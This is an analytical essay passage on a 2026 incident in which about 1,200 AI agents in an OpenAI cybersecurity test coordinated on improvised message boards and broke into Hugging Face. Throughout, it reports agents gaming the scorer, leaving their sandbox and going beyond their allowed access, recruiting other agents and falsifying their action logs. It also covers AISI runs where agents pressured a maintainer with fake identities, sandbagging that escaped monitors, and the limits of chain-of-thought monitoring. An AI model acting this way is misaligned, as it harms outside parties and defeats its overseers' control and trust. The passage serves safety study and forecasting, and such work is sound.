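The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two METR staff and a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. On 8 July, an agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for help in a store of software packages that all the agents shared. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting messages there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 had exchanged over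 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They did not need to steal the answers, because within hours of setting up the message board they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They held back because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags.

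OpenAI says more simply that the agents were looking for solutions to the tasks. The two accounts partly overlap, since *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists finding particular solutions among the agents' less common reasons. METR's account has more support because it draws on the agents' own messages and reasoning, but OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators also had to leave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

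### Warnings since May

The message board of 8 July was not the first. OpenAI's report gives this sequence:

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | In training, began leaving notes for one another | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed some of this and some of the notes |
| 27 June | Explored the internal network during an ExploitGym run | Staff investigated an alert, found the message board and advised that the run could continue |
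| 4–6 July | Overloaded the shared store, which went offline | Engineers found that agents had taken control of it, replaced it and closed the gaps they knew of |
| 7–8 July | Set up new message boards within a day of restarting | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July |

When the tests resumed on 7 July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that OpenAI missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

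The staff who handled the alert of 27 June had most of the facts they needed. They knew that agents in the test were using the store to exchange messages and move through the network, but they didn't see how serious this was. Failing to understand available information counts as limited observation under the definitions used here. Judging the staff's decision fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

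Replacing the store was also a rough test of whether agents would create a board again. OpenAI says the replacement erased all the old messages, yet agents had a new board running within a day. About five hours later, another agent set up a second board without knowing about the first. These repetitions were not independent, because part of the research model's training took place while the earlier board existed, and OpenAI thinks that training reinforced the habit. For a forecaster, that training is another reason to expect a new board. It was much harder to foresee which board would become popular. The first stayed small while the second grew to over 70,000 messages and files, much as a song could succeed in one Music Lab world and fail in another.

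OpenAI could also have examined the test itself. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited with the intended flaw, so an agent cannot pass those tasks honestly. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with a larger reasoning budget were also more likely to join. Model size would have been a less useful predictor, since OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

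For a decade, OpenAI had studied *reward hacking*, which means scoring well without doing the intended task. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had recently documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving at all the major AI companies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had been measuring how often models cheat. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least sometimes, and that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs. AISI published these figures about a week after the attack, but the measurement did not depend on it.

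### Agents that help one another

Even people who followed the subject closely did not expect cooperation on this scale. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, lists her own mistakes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). When she began, OpenAI had already announced that several models were involved. She assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, that reports of agents "leaving notes" might be garbled, and that the agents were trying to get the answers. She was wrong about an event that had already happened, but she was working from public information, and the evidence of its true scale was in OpenAI's records.

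A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* reasonably argues that people had long predicted that capable AI agents would cooperate and deceive in pursuit of an arbitrary goal, but had not predicted details such as the recruiters.

The recruiters were agents that looked for other agents with little of their budget left and pressed them to volunteer for experiments. An experiment would probably ruin the volunteer's own task, but the group might learn something about the scorer from it. Several volunteers ended their runs this way. A test of a single agent cannot reveal this behaviour, because there is no other agent to recruit it or use its findings.

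Sharing also changes how much rare failures matter. Suppose one agent in a thousand would find a way into some system. In 100 separate tests, a developer would have about a 10% chance of seeing this at least once, and would probably record it as a rare failure. But if 1,200 agents share what they find, there is about a 70% chance that at least one succeeds, and then all of them can get in.

Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, and another confirmed it and posted the details. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. The chance that a particular agent would attack Hugging Face therefore depended heavily on what another agent had just posted. Methods that forecast rare failures from separate queries, such as the one Jones and colleagues tested on Claude, do not account for this dependence.

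A few agents had a large influence on the rest. One had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. It took over the founder's research and sent hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, and activity fell sharply. METR does not know why they stopped.

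Nobody can say whether a rerun would produce similar leaders or another attack. OpenAI had cut off access to the research model, so the investigators could not query it or repeat the experiment. A forecaster with records of the agents' training in May could reasonably have put Hugging Face on a short list of likely targets, though the choice may look accidental because the search for a way in began after the board's founder noticed a restricted dataset there. Agents in training had already turned to Hugging Face twice that month, once to look for a missing file and once using other people's accounts.

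### Predicting a stronger player

An older argument is that nobody can predict the details of what a more capable agent will do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, illustrates it with chess. An ordinary player can't predict a grandmaster's moves, because if she could, she could play that well herself. She can still predict with great confidence that she will lose. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has turned the claim about moves into a proof by contradiction. If a person could always predict a superintelligent system's decisions, she could make the same decisions and so would be as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the assumption that it is more intelligent.

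The proof seems sound, but it only rules out predicting *every* decision. An ordinary player can often see that a grandmaster is about to recapture a queen. The proof also applies only to people who work out the moves by thinking. Someone with a copy of a chess program can learn its next move by running it, even if she barely knows the rules. Developers have copies of their own models, but to predict 1,200 agents this way they would also need a copy of everything the agents interact with.

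The July attack fits the first half of the argument better than the second. Nobody foresaw the agents' exact moves, but the agents needn't be more intelligent than people for that to happen, because a thousand agents working for days make more moves than anyone can follow.

The second half would have misled a forecaster. As far as METR could tell, the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer, although many of them stopped before they could submit anything. They also missed the easiest route to a passing score because of a false belief. For these agents, past behaviour was a better guide than competence. A forecaster who knew how OpenAI scored the test and assumed that the agents would choose the best strategy would have expected them to submit their flags on 9 July and stop, and would not have predicted the attack. Someone who had read about the events of May and June would have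 correctly expected another message board and more cheating.

The chess argument also assumes that the forecaster knows the system's goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who works on AI safety, doubts that anyone does. Ruwitch's August 2026 radio report, *Recent AI 'escapes' are a warning*, quotes him on what objectives a system has after training to imitate humans, "it beats me, right? And it beats them [the designers]." The report also paraphrases Russell as saying that AI systems, like people, are extremely complex and "ultimately unpredictable". The direct quotation, however, is about ignorance, which better measurement might reduce.

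Some of the ignorance turned out to be reducible. The agents' messages show that they were trying to get a passing score. It is less clear why so many of them helped the group when this did nothing for their own scores. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents using an official tool, and it believes that their use of improvised channels grew out of that training.

### From a surprise to a rate

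Two weeks after the attack, AISI was also surprised by the behaviour of agents in its own tests. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, using seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused. AISI found no evidence of harm, but says it had not anticipated behaviour of this extent and severity.

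Models acted out of bounds in ten of 122 runs (about 8%), but the rate varied widely between models. Of the 19 separate actions AISI counted, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. This implies that Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in one of its 35 (3%). The other five models did so in none of their 44 runs, but by the rule of three, their combined rate could still be as high as about 7%.

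The runs were not independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. If they had been independent, the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate would be about 5% to 14%. In some runs, AISI had also worded the task wrongly, so the agent believed it could not succeed within the rules. The wording error doesn't explain every case, since agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

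AISI later used simulated attacks to test for this kind of behaviour in GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, the model exceeded the limits of its task in a minority of cases, even when the instructions stated those limits explicitly. Its actions included simulated supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install.

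After the July attack, OpenAI built a version of ExploitGym to measure whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its assigned scope. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, Sol did so in 48.2% of cases without its usual safeguards and Astra in 0.0%. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for leaving out independent evaluations in which Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks and created fake identities.

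Both results may be correct. The tests offer different temptations, and OpenAI designed its test after a failure that it was also trying to train out of its models. A developer who ran only OpenAI's test might conclude that Astra never leaves its assigned scope. Behaviour also depends on the instructions and software a model runs with. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with the ones customers get. A measured rate therefore applies to a model in a particular setting, and a forecaster needs to know how similar the next setting will be.

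With these figures, people can track from model to model a behaviour that was once unforeseen, as happened with emergent misalignment. But the figures are counts of runs, so a run with one minor breach adds as much as one with a long campaign of deception. They are also of little use for predicting how groups behave. Multiplying the rate for a single agent by 1,200 would not predict July's events, because most of the agents that joined the attack did so after others had shown them how.

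### Reading the agents' reasoning

Investigators learned of the agents' false belief from the *chain of thought*, the intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes down. METR also saw in it that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the group. At least one agent decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it.

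In some places, the chain of thought was a more reliable record than the list of the agents' actions. At least 20% of the agents in METR's dataset expressed a clear interest in altering the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of which appeared to be small tests. The agents showed no interest in altering their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. METR isn't sure why, but one possibility is that the agents had learned in training that scorers ignore the reasoning.

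OpenAI then used chains of thought to review millions of older records from training and testing. In runs that contributed to the research model, cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common as training went on, and some of the probing attempts earned a reward. Serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, also rose sharply. A monitor that only counted incidents would have missed this rise, because unauthorised communication overall was about as frequent at the end of training as at the beginning.

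All of this was on record before July. OpenAI had been monitoring chains of thought, but mainly for agents that wrote code for its staff, and much less in training and testing. It says its present monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the system after learning what to look for, and the system's usefulness depends on how many false alarms it raises. An alert can also change nothing, as on 27 June. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff have 30 minutes to establish that an alert of the most serious kind is false, and should otherwise pause the activity.

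Cooperation is harder to monitor than individual cheating. Another commenter on the LessWrong page worries that no single transcript will show that agents are working together against their instructions, and that a person handling alerts from hundreds of agents will see only summaries written by other models. METR's experience supports the concern. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing to analyse roughly a week of activity, and the model-written summaries sometimes made malicious acts sound harmless.

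Chain-of-thought monitoring may also be getting less effective. Futurum Group reports that Astra's chains of thought are shorter and more compressed than Sol's, so they give a monitor less information. In adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, even by monitors built to catch this. Because the model under observation produces the chain of thought, each round of training can change how much it reveals, whereas a new weather satellite does not make the atmosphere harder to observe. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline unless it has new ways to check its models' behaviour, and its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* calls for auditing methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought.
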